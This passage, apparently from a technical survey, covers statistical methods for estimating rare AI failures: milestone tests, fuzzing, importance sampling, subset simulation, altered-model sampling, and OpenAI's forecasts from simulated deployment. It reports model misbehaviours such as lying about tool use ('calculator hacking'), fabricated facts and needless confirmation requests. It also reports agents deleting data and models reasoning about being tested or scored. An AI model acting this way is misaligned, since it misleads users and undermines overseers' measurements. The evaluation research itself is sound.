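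If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts, because the chance of completion after 11 is already 1.2%. The same 40 failures are therefore fairly reassuring about an agent that has to start again each time, but provide almost no reassurance about one that keeps its progress. A language-model agent's files and accounts often survive a failed step, so for many tasks it is probably more accurate to assume that progress is kept. Other tasks fall between the two cases because checkpoints save the agent's progress at only some milestones.

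The difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. To certify that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 failed test attempts if every failure erases all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the tester needs about 16 million.

### Prepared states and hidden causes

All these limits rest on the assumption that from any point the agent reaches in service, whatever happened before, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than from the state the tester prepared. The test doesn't check this. The assumption could fail if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if its own work on the first milestone makes the second easier than the tester's preparation did. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another way to the goal.

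*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that agents do finish tasks without passing every milestone in order. It compared milestone estimates with 100 runs of the whole task, for each of ten tasks. The agent was mostly GPT-4o, and each step of a task depended on the one before. When a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When any run that ended with the right answer counted, the true success rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. For a harmful task, estimates that are too low make the agent look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be larger in complex work such as repairing a big program, where an agent can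 tackle the problems in many different orders.

Multiplying the probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the agent follows the expected route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones and a hidden cause that is either present or absent for a whole series of attempts. The cause is present with probability r, and every attempt succeeds if it is present and fails if it is absent. A tester who starts each test afresh will find a success rate of r at both milestones and conclude that the chance of passing both in two attempts is r². The true chance is r, because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second. The hidden cause might be a security hole that exists on some computers and lets the agent complete every step of the task.

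If r is 8.8%, multiplication gives 0.8% for two milestones and 0.006% for four, but the true chance is 8.8% in both cases. For the four-milestone task, the tester would have got the same bound from 40 failed attempts at the whole task, so dividing it into milestones would have gained nothing. The tester also couldn't discover such a cause from the Gemini results, because that would require checking whether an agent that passes one milestone is more likely to pass the next, and neither model passed any.

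## Finding and measuring failures too rare for ordinary sampling

If a policy fails once in 110,000 rollouts, a tester who runs 10,000 random ones has a 91% chance of seeing no failure at all. The tester has a better chance of finding a failure with the same number of rollouts if they concentrate on situations where failure is more likely. With a correction, they can also use these rollouts to estimate the failure probability p.

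### Why a found failure gives no rate

Uesato and colleagues define failure search as a task in which the tester uses earlier results to choose each starting state and stops at the first failure. A good search finds a failure in few rollouts. In risk estimation, the tester wants an estimate close to the true failure probability p, for example one that is within a factor of three of p 95% of the time.

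If the tester knew f(x), the chance of failure from each starting state x, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly from the state with the highest f(x). How often that state comes up in use makes no difference to the search. Suppose that policy A fails half the time from one state that comes up once in a billion rollouts, and never fails from any other. The ideal search finds a failure in two rollouts on average, although p, the chance of failure in ordinary use, is 1 in 2 billion. Policy B fails 1% of the time from every state, so the ideal search takes 100 rollouts on average and p is 1%. Policy A's failure is much easier to find, even though policy A is 20 million times less likely to fail in ordinary use.

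### Searching by fuzzing

Fuzzing is a method from software testing in which a program generates large numbers of inputs and makes small changes to the most promising ones. When the system under test is a policy, the input is usually a starting state. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, has five steps:

1. Draw a pool of starting states at random and run the policy from each.
2. Run the policy again from a slightly shifted copy of each state, and record how much this changes the reward, the score that the policy learned to maximise in training.
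3. Pick a state from the pool, favouring those where the shift made a large difference, and change it at random.
4. Run the policy from the changed state and record any failure.
5. If there was no failure, add the changed state to the pool if it led to a lower reward than the original, or if the rollout passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states. Then return to step 3.

The check for unfamiliar sequences, called coverage guidance, was the main feature of the method. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that the method worked better without it. After they corrected errors in the original code, a version without coverage guidance found more failures in three of the four original tasks. They then rewrote both versions from the published description and ran 5,000 tests with each on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many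 failures in all seven, including 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The coverage calculations also more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA.

Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was landing a simulated spacecraft, where the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting states, the lowest rate of the seven. One task isn't enough to conclude that fuzzing loses its advantage whenever failures are rare, but 0.5% is about 550 times the failure rate of a policy that fails once in 110,000 rollouts. A search also has little information to guide it when failures are rare. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pass/fail verdict doesn't show how close the policy came to failing.

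*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, using an updated MDPFuzz. The table shows the results for one driving policy in CARLA, averaged over five 12-hour runs. A crash here means the car collided or did not reach its destination in time, and a more reliable policy succeeded in the same situation.

| Method | Tests run | Distinct crashes | Crashes as a share of tests |
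|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9% |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8% |

The policy was the same in every row, but only the random-testing figure in the last column estimates how often it crashes in randomly generated situations. Quoting MDPFuzz's 15.2% as the crash rate would more than double that estimate, and quoting SeqDivFuzz's 3.8% would nearly halve it. The number of crashes also varied widely between runs of the same fuzzer. On two simpler tasks, random testing found more crashes than any fuzzer except MDPFuzz, largely because it spends no time deciding what to try next.

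A large number of crashes may also come from very few faults. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved, those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups, while the smaller number from random testing fell into about six. Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures instead of as many as possible. Their method, listed in the table as QDFuzz, keeps the worst case found for each kind of behaviour.

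### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a failure in an unsafe policy. Suppose a tester runs a search on many policies with known failure probabilities, and within an hour it finds a failure in 95% of those that fail more than once in 10,000 rollouts. If an hour's search of a new policy finds nothing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000. This assumes the new policy's failures are as easy to find as those of the earlier policies. If the search had caught only 10% of the unsafe policies, finding nothing would be very weak evidence of safety, because the search would also find nothing in 90% of unsafe policies.

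Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in five simulated humanoids by retrying every starting state from which each one's policy had failed during training. This worked well for most of them, but for one of the five it found no failures. Training had taught that policy to cope with the recorded starting states, but it still fell from others.

A search can also give a false impression of progress. Kang and colleagues retrained a walking robot's policy on the crashes that QDFuzz had found. When they ran QDFuzz again, it found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz, another fuzzer, found 31% more than before the retraining. The failure rate on 1,000 random cases also rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Those three extra failures could easily be chance, but they are no evidence that the policy had become much safer. The fuzzers hardly ever found crashes from the same initial states, so a policy can become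 harder for one fuzzer to break while other faults remain or new ones appear.

### Importance sampling

To estimate p from deliberately chosen cases, the tester has to correct for how much more often each case came up in the test than it would have done naturally. Let P(x) be the natural probability of starting state x, and Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The failure probability is

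p = sum over x of P(x) × f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

p = sum over x of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over states drawn with the tester's probabilities. So the tester can draw states according to Q, run one rollout from each, and calculate

estimate of p = average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × c

where c is 1 if the rollout failed and 0 if it did not. Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates average out to p, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every state that can both occur and fail.

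For example, suppose that 1% of starting states are hard and that the policy fails from them 1% of the time. From all other states it never fails, so p is 1 in 10,000. The tester can recognise the hard states but doesn't know either failure rate. In 10,000 ordinary rollouts, the tester expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the tester instead draws hard states half the time, the weights are

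hard states: 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

other states: 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

About 5,000 of the 10,000 rollouts now start from hard states, and about 50 of them fail. The estimate is

50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 1 in 10,000

The number of failures typically varies by about seven either way, so the estimate has a typical error of 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 rollouts to be as precise.

### When the tester neglects states that also fail

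In this example, the 5,000 rollouts from the other states look like a waste. A tester who felt sure that those states were safe could draw only hard states, each with a weight of 0.01. About 100 of the 10,000 rollouts would fail, and the estimate would again be 1 in 10,000. But suppose that the other states actually fail once in 1,000 rollouts. The true failure probability is then

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00109

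which is 11 times the estimate. The results contain no sign of the mistake, and running more rollouts would only make the wrong figure more precise. If the tester had divided the rollouts equally, about five of those from the other states would have failed. With a weight of 1.98 each, they would have brought the estimate up to about the right value.

Drawing the other states very rarely is hardly better than leaving them out. Suppose only one rollout in 1,000 starts from them, which gives each a weight of 990. A test of 10,000 rollouts then includes about ten of them. In 99% of tests, all ten pass and the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000. In the remaining 1%, a single failure adds 990/10,000, or 9.9%, to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual test gives a figure that is far too low.

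Importance sampling can also give a looser bound than ordinary sampling when no failures appear. Suppose all 10,000 rollouts in the equally divided test pass. The 5,000 that started from the other states bound the failure probability there at 0.06% with 95% confidence. Those states make up 99% of natural cases, so the upper bound on p can't be much lower, whereas 10,000 ordinary rollouts without a failure would have bounded p at 0.03%. To get a tighter bound by testing risky cases, the tester needs some separate reason to believe that the other states are safe.

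### A failure predictor trained on weaker policies

In most tests, nobody can tell in advance which starting states are hard. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a neural network can learn to predict this. They proved that the estimate is most precise when Q(x) is proportional to

P(x) × √f(x)

A state with four times the failure probability of another should therefore come up twice as often, relative to how common each is naturally. The tester draws a state at random, uses the predictor to estimate f(x), and keeps the state with probability equal to the square root of that estimate. The tester can discard most states because running the predictor takes far less computation than running a rollout.

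A predictor needs failures to learn from, but in the median case the humanoid policy fell only once in 110,000 rollouts. Training the policy had taken about 300,000, so collecting enough failures would have required more rollouts than the training itself. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the same policy fell much more often. They also gave the predictor data on how far training had progressed and how much randomness the trainers had added to the policy's actions.

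They searched for a failure by drawing a batch of natural starting states, running the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating until the policy failed. They estimated p with importance sampling. The table shows how many rollouts each task took. The search figures are medians over five policies.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
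| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate p within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate p within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of rollouts needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but the number needed to estimate p by a factor of only 34. Estimation gained less because a good estimate has to include all the kinds of failure that contribute much to p, whereas a search needs to find only the easiest kind. Search time fell by a smaller factor than the number of rollouts because training the predictor took 70 minutes. Including training, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to about an hour and a quarter.

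The predictor also helped in choosing between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 humanoid checkpoints by ordinary sampling and saw no failures in 36 of them, so they could not rank those 36. Importance sampling with the predictor soon identified the weaker ones, and the checkpoint it selected was less than a third as likely to fail as one picked at random from the 36.

This method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in related ways. The predictor only has to get the relative risks of different states right. If every state is 1,000 times less dangerous for the final policy than for a weaker version, the tester will still draw the same states. The method becomes unreliable if the final policy fails in situations that earlier versions handled well, perhaps because late training damaged a skill. The predictor would then rate those situations as safe, the tester would hardly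 ever draw them, and the estimate would usually be too low.

Uesato and colleagues had good evidence that this did not happen in their two tasks, because they checked the estimates against 20 million ordinary rollouts of the humanoid and 5 million of the car. Nobody can make that check when failures are much rarer or when each rollout needs a real robot. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling alongside importance sampling, and using the ordinary estimate if ordinary sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of rollouts, but it catches failures that importance sampling neglects only if they are common enough for ordinary sampling to find.

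### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another family of methods approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Engineers have used one of them, subset simulation, for more than two decades to estimate how likely structures are to fail. A close relative is called multilevel splitting. Suppose that a robot fails if it touches an obstacle. Before it can do so, it has to come within two metres, then within one metre, and so on. The failure probability is a product:

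p = P(within 2 m) × P(within 1 m, given within 2 m) × … × P(contact, given the stage before)

If there are five factors and each is 1 in 10, then p is 1 in 100,000. A tester can estimate each factor from a moderate number of rollouts, in these steps:

1. Run a batch of random cases and score each by how close it came to failure.
2. Keep the top 10%. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold for the next stage.
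3. Make small random changes to the surviving cases until there is a full batch again, rejecting any change that takes a case back below the threshold. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the natural proportions between the remaining cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches failure, then count the share of the last batch that failed.
5. Multiply that share by 0.1 for every stage completed.

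*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a typical error of 10% takes about 10 million ordinary samples, while subset simulation with 20,000 samples per stage needs about 100,000 in all. Making the failure ten times rarer adds only one more stage to the subset simulation.

The method needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer, and a score that works for some failures may be misleading for others. The Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses did not hit anything. With a score based on distance to other vehicles, those trips could have counted as safe, and the stages would then have led the search away from them.

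SCARCE replaces the hand-made score with a learned one. Wang and colleagues feed labelled examples of failures and normal cases into a neural network and treat each example's activations at one internal layer as a point in space. If the failures lie in a different region from the normal cases, the method can score a new case by how close it is to the failure region. The tester therefore needs some failures to begin with, though these need not come from the natural distribution.

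The first test of SCARCE used a program that reads handwritten digits. On average, small random changes to an image made the program misread it 0.40% of the time. SCARCE's estimates were also about 0.40%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. This shows that a learned score can work well, but failures at a rate of 0.4% are not rare, and the program was not a policy acting over many steps.

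Their second test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a language model to ignore its safety training. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues obtained small probabilities by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers, for example one user in 1,000, and assuming that nobody else would receive a harmful answer. The test therefore did not involve finding a behaviour that the model itself rarely shows. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28%. The estimates also depended on a correction based on labelled attacks. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different kind of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. A new correction reduced it to 2.9%, but a developer can't prepare one for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

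SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, if its assumptions hold, there is at most a 5% chance that its estimate is at least 20 times the true probability, p. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore supports the claim that p is at least about 1 in 200,000. The guarantee doesn't set an upper limit on p, which a developer would need to show that a policy is safe.

### Sampling from an altered language model

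Besides changing how often different situations come up, someone testing a language model can keep the prompt fixed and make rare answers more common. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the tester can calculate the importance weight of a whole answer exactly.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make a copy of the model and train the copy to produce the rare event more often. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each one by

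product over all tokens of (original probability / altered probability)

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 and 0.25 in the copy. Its weight is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016. The same formula would work for an agent that uses tools, because the chance that a tool returns a particular result after a particular action is the same for both models and cancels out.

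Small differences add up over a long answer. If the copy gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% lower than the original does, the weight of the answer is about 190. The copy therefore has to make the event more common without neglecting any of the main ways in which the original model would produce it. Training has three parts:

- A stand-in score rewards changes that make the event more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, the score is the average logarithm of that word's probability at each position.
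- A penalty discourages the copy from departing from the original model's probabilities at each token.
- After every round, the program checks how uneven the importance weights are and raises the penalty if they are too uneven.

The training doesn't need any examples of the event. According to Yang and colleagues, this is an advantage over Angell and colleagues' method for estimating the probability of harmful answers, which needs some harmful answers to start from. That method made sampling 10 to 20 times more efficient for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

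### How well the altered models worked

Yang and colleagues tested Iterative Unalignment on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most required a certain token to appear in a short continuation of a story. For example, GPT-2 Small includes the word "Sorceress" in the first 50 tokens after "Once upon a time" in about six of every 100,000 continuations. The researchers chose such events because their true probabilities are easy to calculate. At every step, the model gives a probability for the target token even if it produces a different one, so each ordinary continuation provides information about the event even if it doesn't occur.

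For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, an estimate from about 1,100 altered 50-token continuations was within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copies, the average gain over ordinary sampling for this group was more than 800-fold. An estimate this rough may still be good enough to decide whether a risk of 1 in 10 million deserves attention.

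The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. With training included, the largest gain was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. Ordinary sampling was more efficient for the three-word events more common than 1 in 10,000. The models were also small, with about 120 million parameters in GPT-2 Small and 2.6 billion in Gemma-2. The method needed about four times as many samples with Gemma-2 as with GPT-2 Small to reach the same accuracy on 10-token continuations.

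Yang and colleagues also tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that, like step 3 of subset simulation, makes small changes to existing answers. Although it had more computing time than Iterative Unalignment, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. One likely reason is that the rare answers differ greatly from one another, so a series of small changes seldom leads from one to another.

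Each estimate gives f(x) for one prompt, not p for a whole deployment. To get p, a tester would have to average f(x) over the prompts that users send. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues account for variation between prompts, but they extrapolate to the riskiest prompts instead of measuring how often a rare answer occurs.

Real harms also lack the convenient features of a single word. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. They suggest using the probability of a delete command as the stand-in score, since the harm can't occur without one. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, this score would not make overwriting more common. The copy might never overwrite the data in the test, and the importance weights of the deletions could still look even. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the tester can't tell from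 the observed weights whether the copy has missed a route to failure. The tester would then report a probability that covers only deletions, without knowing that it is too low.

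## Whether the tested situations match those of use

Importance sampling can correct for a test that contains too many risky cases when the tester knows how common each case is in use. Often nobody knows this, as when a company tests a household robot in a simulator before it has entered any home, or a language model before any customer has typed a prompt. An upper confidence bound from such a test applies only to the test distribution, unless the tester can also put an upper limit on how far the use distribution differs from it.

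### A simple correction

Suppose engineers test a driverless car in July, when schools are closed, and put it into service in September. Let T(x) be the share of situation x in the test and U(x) its share in use. If the car is equally likely to fail in a given situation in both months, f(x) stays the same, and

p in use − p in test = sum over x of [U(x) − T(x)] × f(x)

Situations that are rarer in use than in the test can only lower this sum. For the others, f(x) is at most 1, so together they add no more than the total of U(x) − T(x) over all the situations that have become more common. That total is the total variation distance between the two distributions, written d. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Therefore

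p in use ≤ p in test + d

Suppose one September trip in 5,000 includes a stopped school bus, no July trip does, and nothing else changes. Then d is 2 in 10,000. If 30,000 clean July trips bound p at 1 in 10,000, the bound for September is 3 in 10,000. The engineers can't lower this bound to 1 in 10,000 by driving more in July, because d alone is twice that. The correction must be this large because the July trips contain no information about how the car responds to stopped school buses, and it might drive past every one.

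Even a small d can therefore make the bound useless. If 1% of situations change, the bound is at least 1%, which is 100 times a target of 1 in 10,000. Showing that d is small also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that situations missing from the test make up less than 1 in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 random situations from real use, and every one must be of a kind the test includes. It would be better for a tester with that data to build the test from it.

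The formula also assumes that f(x) is the same in testing and in use. If the simulated road grips the tyres better than the real one, the car may be safe in the test but crash in use from the same starting state. The tester then has to compare the distributions of whole traces, for which d is at least as large as it is for starting states.

### Allowing for an imperfect simulator

Engineers who test robots in simulation face both problems. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) start from the Clopper-Pearson bound and assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, then work out what happens when it doesn't.

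Suppose a policy fails 0.05% of the time in the simulator and 0.15% of the time on the real robot. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 simulated rollouts will report a 95% upper bound of 0.10%, which is below the real robot's failure rate. This happens 22% of the time, whereas a 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. With 30,000 rollouts, the bound is almost always too low because it is close to the simulator's 0.05%. As Vincent and colleagues point out, more precise bounds are more sensitive to a mismatch.

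Their remedy is to state a gap g in advance, the most by which the real failure probability could exceed the simulated one, and add it:

upper bound on p in reality = upper bound on p in simulation + g

This looks like the total variation correction, but g can be much smaller than d. A simulator that draws clouds badly produces images that no real camera would record, so d is close to 1. But g is zero if the clouds don't affect the robot's chance of falling.

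Vincent and colleagues checked the formula on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that fails if its body leaves a set range of heights. They changed how much the robot's starting state varied, so that the "real" robot differed from the one in the test, and computed bounds that allowed for gaps of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. The bounds kept their stated confidence whenever the true difference was within the gap allowed for.

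Choosing g is hard. Vincent and colleagues suggest using past experience or comparing simulated rollouts with real ones. But suppose a tester runs 300 rollouts on the real robot and sees no failures. These rollouts directly bound the real failure probability at 1%. They also show that g is at most 1%, but adding that to a simulated bound of 0.1% gives 1.1%, which is looser than the bound from the real rollouts alone. The simulator helps only if the tester can justify a small g in some other way, such as with a long record of comparisons on similar robots.

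Another approach is to measure the mismatch one step at a time. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses data to bound the distance between a model's prediction and the average next state of a noisy system, for each state and action. It also gives the probability that the bound is right. However, a bound on the average doesn't rule out a rare, large slip that could make the robot fall.

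A tester can also skip the simulator and run the policy directly in each new environment, as Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) do with robot policies in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*. They note that robotics researchers commonly run fewer than 50 rollouts on real hardware. Even 50 rollouts without a failure only give an upper bound of 5.8% on p. The distribution of situations can also shift during a real test, for example if the light changes as the sun sets.

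### A new mix of known situations

The correction can be much smaller if the tester knows which situations have become more common. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied this for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each kind of emergency puts a different demand on the software, and the standard bound requires the tests to contain each kind in the same proportion as in real operation. But the proportions may differ between plants, and nobody knows exactly how often a rare emergency will occur.

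If the software has passed nᵢ tests of kind i, and that kind makes up a share uᵢ of emergencies in use, the 95% bound is approximately

3 × the largest value of uᵢ / nᵢ

Only the largest value counts because the clean record limits failures in all kinds of emergency jointly. The more likely the software is to fail in one kind, the less likely it can be to fail in the others and still fit the record. In the worst case that fits the record, all the risk is in the kind with the fewest tests relative to its use.

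In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the software passes 3,000 tests. The third kind of emergency then turns out to be ten percentage points more common than expected, and the fifth kind ten points less common.

| Kind of emergency | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share in use | 3 × share in use / tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
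| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.08% |

The bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, as if the tester had run 59 tests instead of 3,000. An exact calculation gives 4.0%. The total variation correction would give 10.1%, because it does not use the six clean tests of the third kind.

Extra tests beforehand would have prevented most of this. With 300 more tests of the third kind, the bound stays at or below about 0.22% for any shift of ten percentage points towards one kind of emergency. Adding 300 tests of every kind keeps it at 0.1% but makes the whole test 50% longer.

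The method needs a complete list of the kinds of emergency, and the tests of each kind must still resemble the emergencies of that kind in use. If a kind has no tests, the software might fail in every emergency of that kind, so the tester has to add that kind's whole share of emergencies to the bound.

### Replaying real conversations

Nobody can list every kind of request that people make of a chatbot. OpenAI therefore takes its test situations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

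1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in service. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which makes a prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
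5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step distinguishes this from most safety tests. A developer who publishes a forecast and then measures the outcome can find out how much the test and use distributions differed in their effects, without calculating d.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses. They used GPT-5 models as graders to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime,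 and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

### How good the forecasts were

The first comparison was between the simulation and Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

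Thirteen cases are not many, and three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties because no model produced extremist content on any of those prompts. Failing to detect a change is a real weakness of a fixed set of prompts, but it is a different error from indicating a change in the wrong direction. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

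The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Before seeing any results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

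| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to improve on. The simulation's forecast was closer than "no change" for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and "no change" is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. The simulation's success in that group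 shows that it can detect large changes, but not that a developer should trust it whenever it predicts one, as the forecast for fabricated facts illustrates.

The team also made some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It registered one set before the release, on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered another on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so they could not have influenced either set. Neither set beat a forecast of "no change" by a statistically significant margin.

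OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. With an error of that size, a developer can tell whether to expect ten bad replies in 100,000 or 100, but the largest errors were far worse.

### The calculator-hacking error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The harm is slight, but the model misleads users about what it did. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found it by running their automatic search on a simulation of that model's deployment, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release.

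For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

Chance in sampling can't explain why the forecast was so low. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, so the forecast corresponds to roughly three cases. For three cases in 200,000, the Clopper-Pearson 95% upper bound is about 4 per 100,000, still only a ninth of the real rate. The bound allows for chance in which conversations were drawn, but not for a difference between the simulation and the live service.

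To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. If the rate of misbehaviour in these replies differs from the rate in GPT-5.4's real ones, the difference can't come from the prefixes, so it measures how unfaithful the simulated environment is. Comparing the same replies with those GPT-5.4 wrote for the older GPT-5.2 prefixes measures the effect of changes in what users ask.

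The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from that which runs ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. New prefixes change how common each situation x is, while an unfaithful environment changes f(x) itself. A method like Bishop and Povyakalo's can correct for the effect of new prefixes but would not have prevented the 21-fold error.

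Changes in the prefixes still matter. A single model's rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers drew prefixes from a long window of past conversations and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next action often depends on things outside the conversation, such as the files on a computer or the contents of a website. OpenAI can't test an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI also can't restore every website and server to its state during the original conversation.

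Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, supply the results of the agent's actions. They tried this on about 120,000 traces of OpenAI employees using Codex. The second model could see the original trace, run commands in a copy of the project's files from that date, look up how tools had responded in other conversations, and read from network services without changing anything.

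To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same conversation, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

Plausible traces may still give the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also compared rates of misbehaviour. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, the rates were close to those in real use. This was a fairly easy test, because a model rerun on its own traffic will often repeat actions whose results are on record. A new model may take different actions, and the simulator then has to make up more of the results. In its simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

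### Whether a model can tell the difference

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be misleading even if the test covers the right topics. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were to GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete trace and asked whether it came from an evaluation or real use. They also measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, and how often it engaged in what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone would check or score its work.

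| Source of the traces | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
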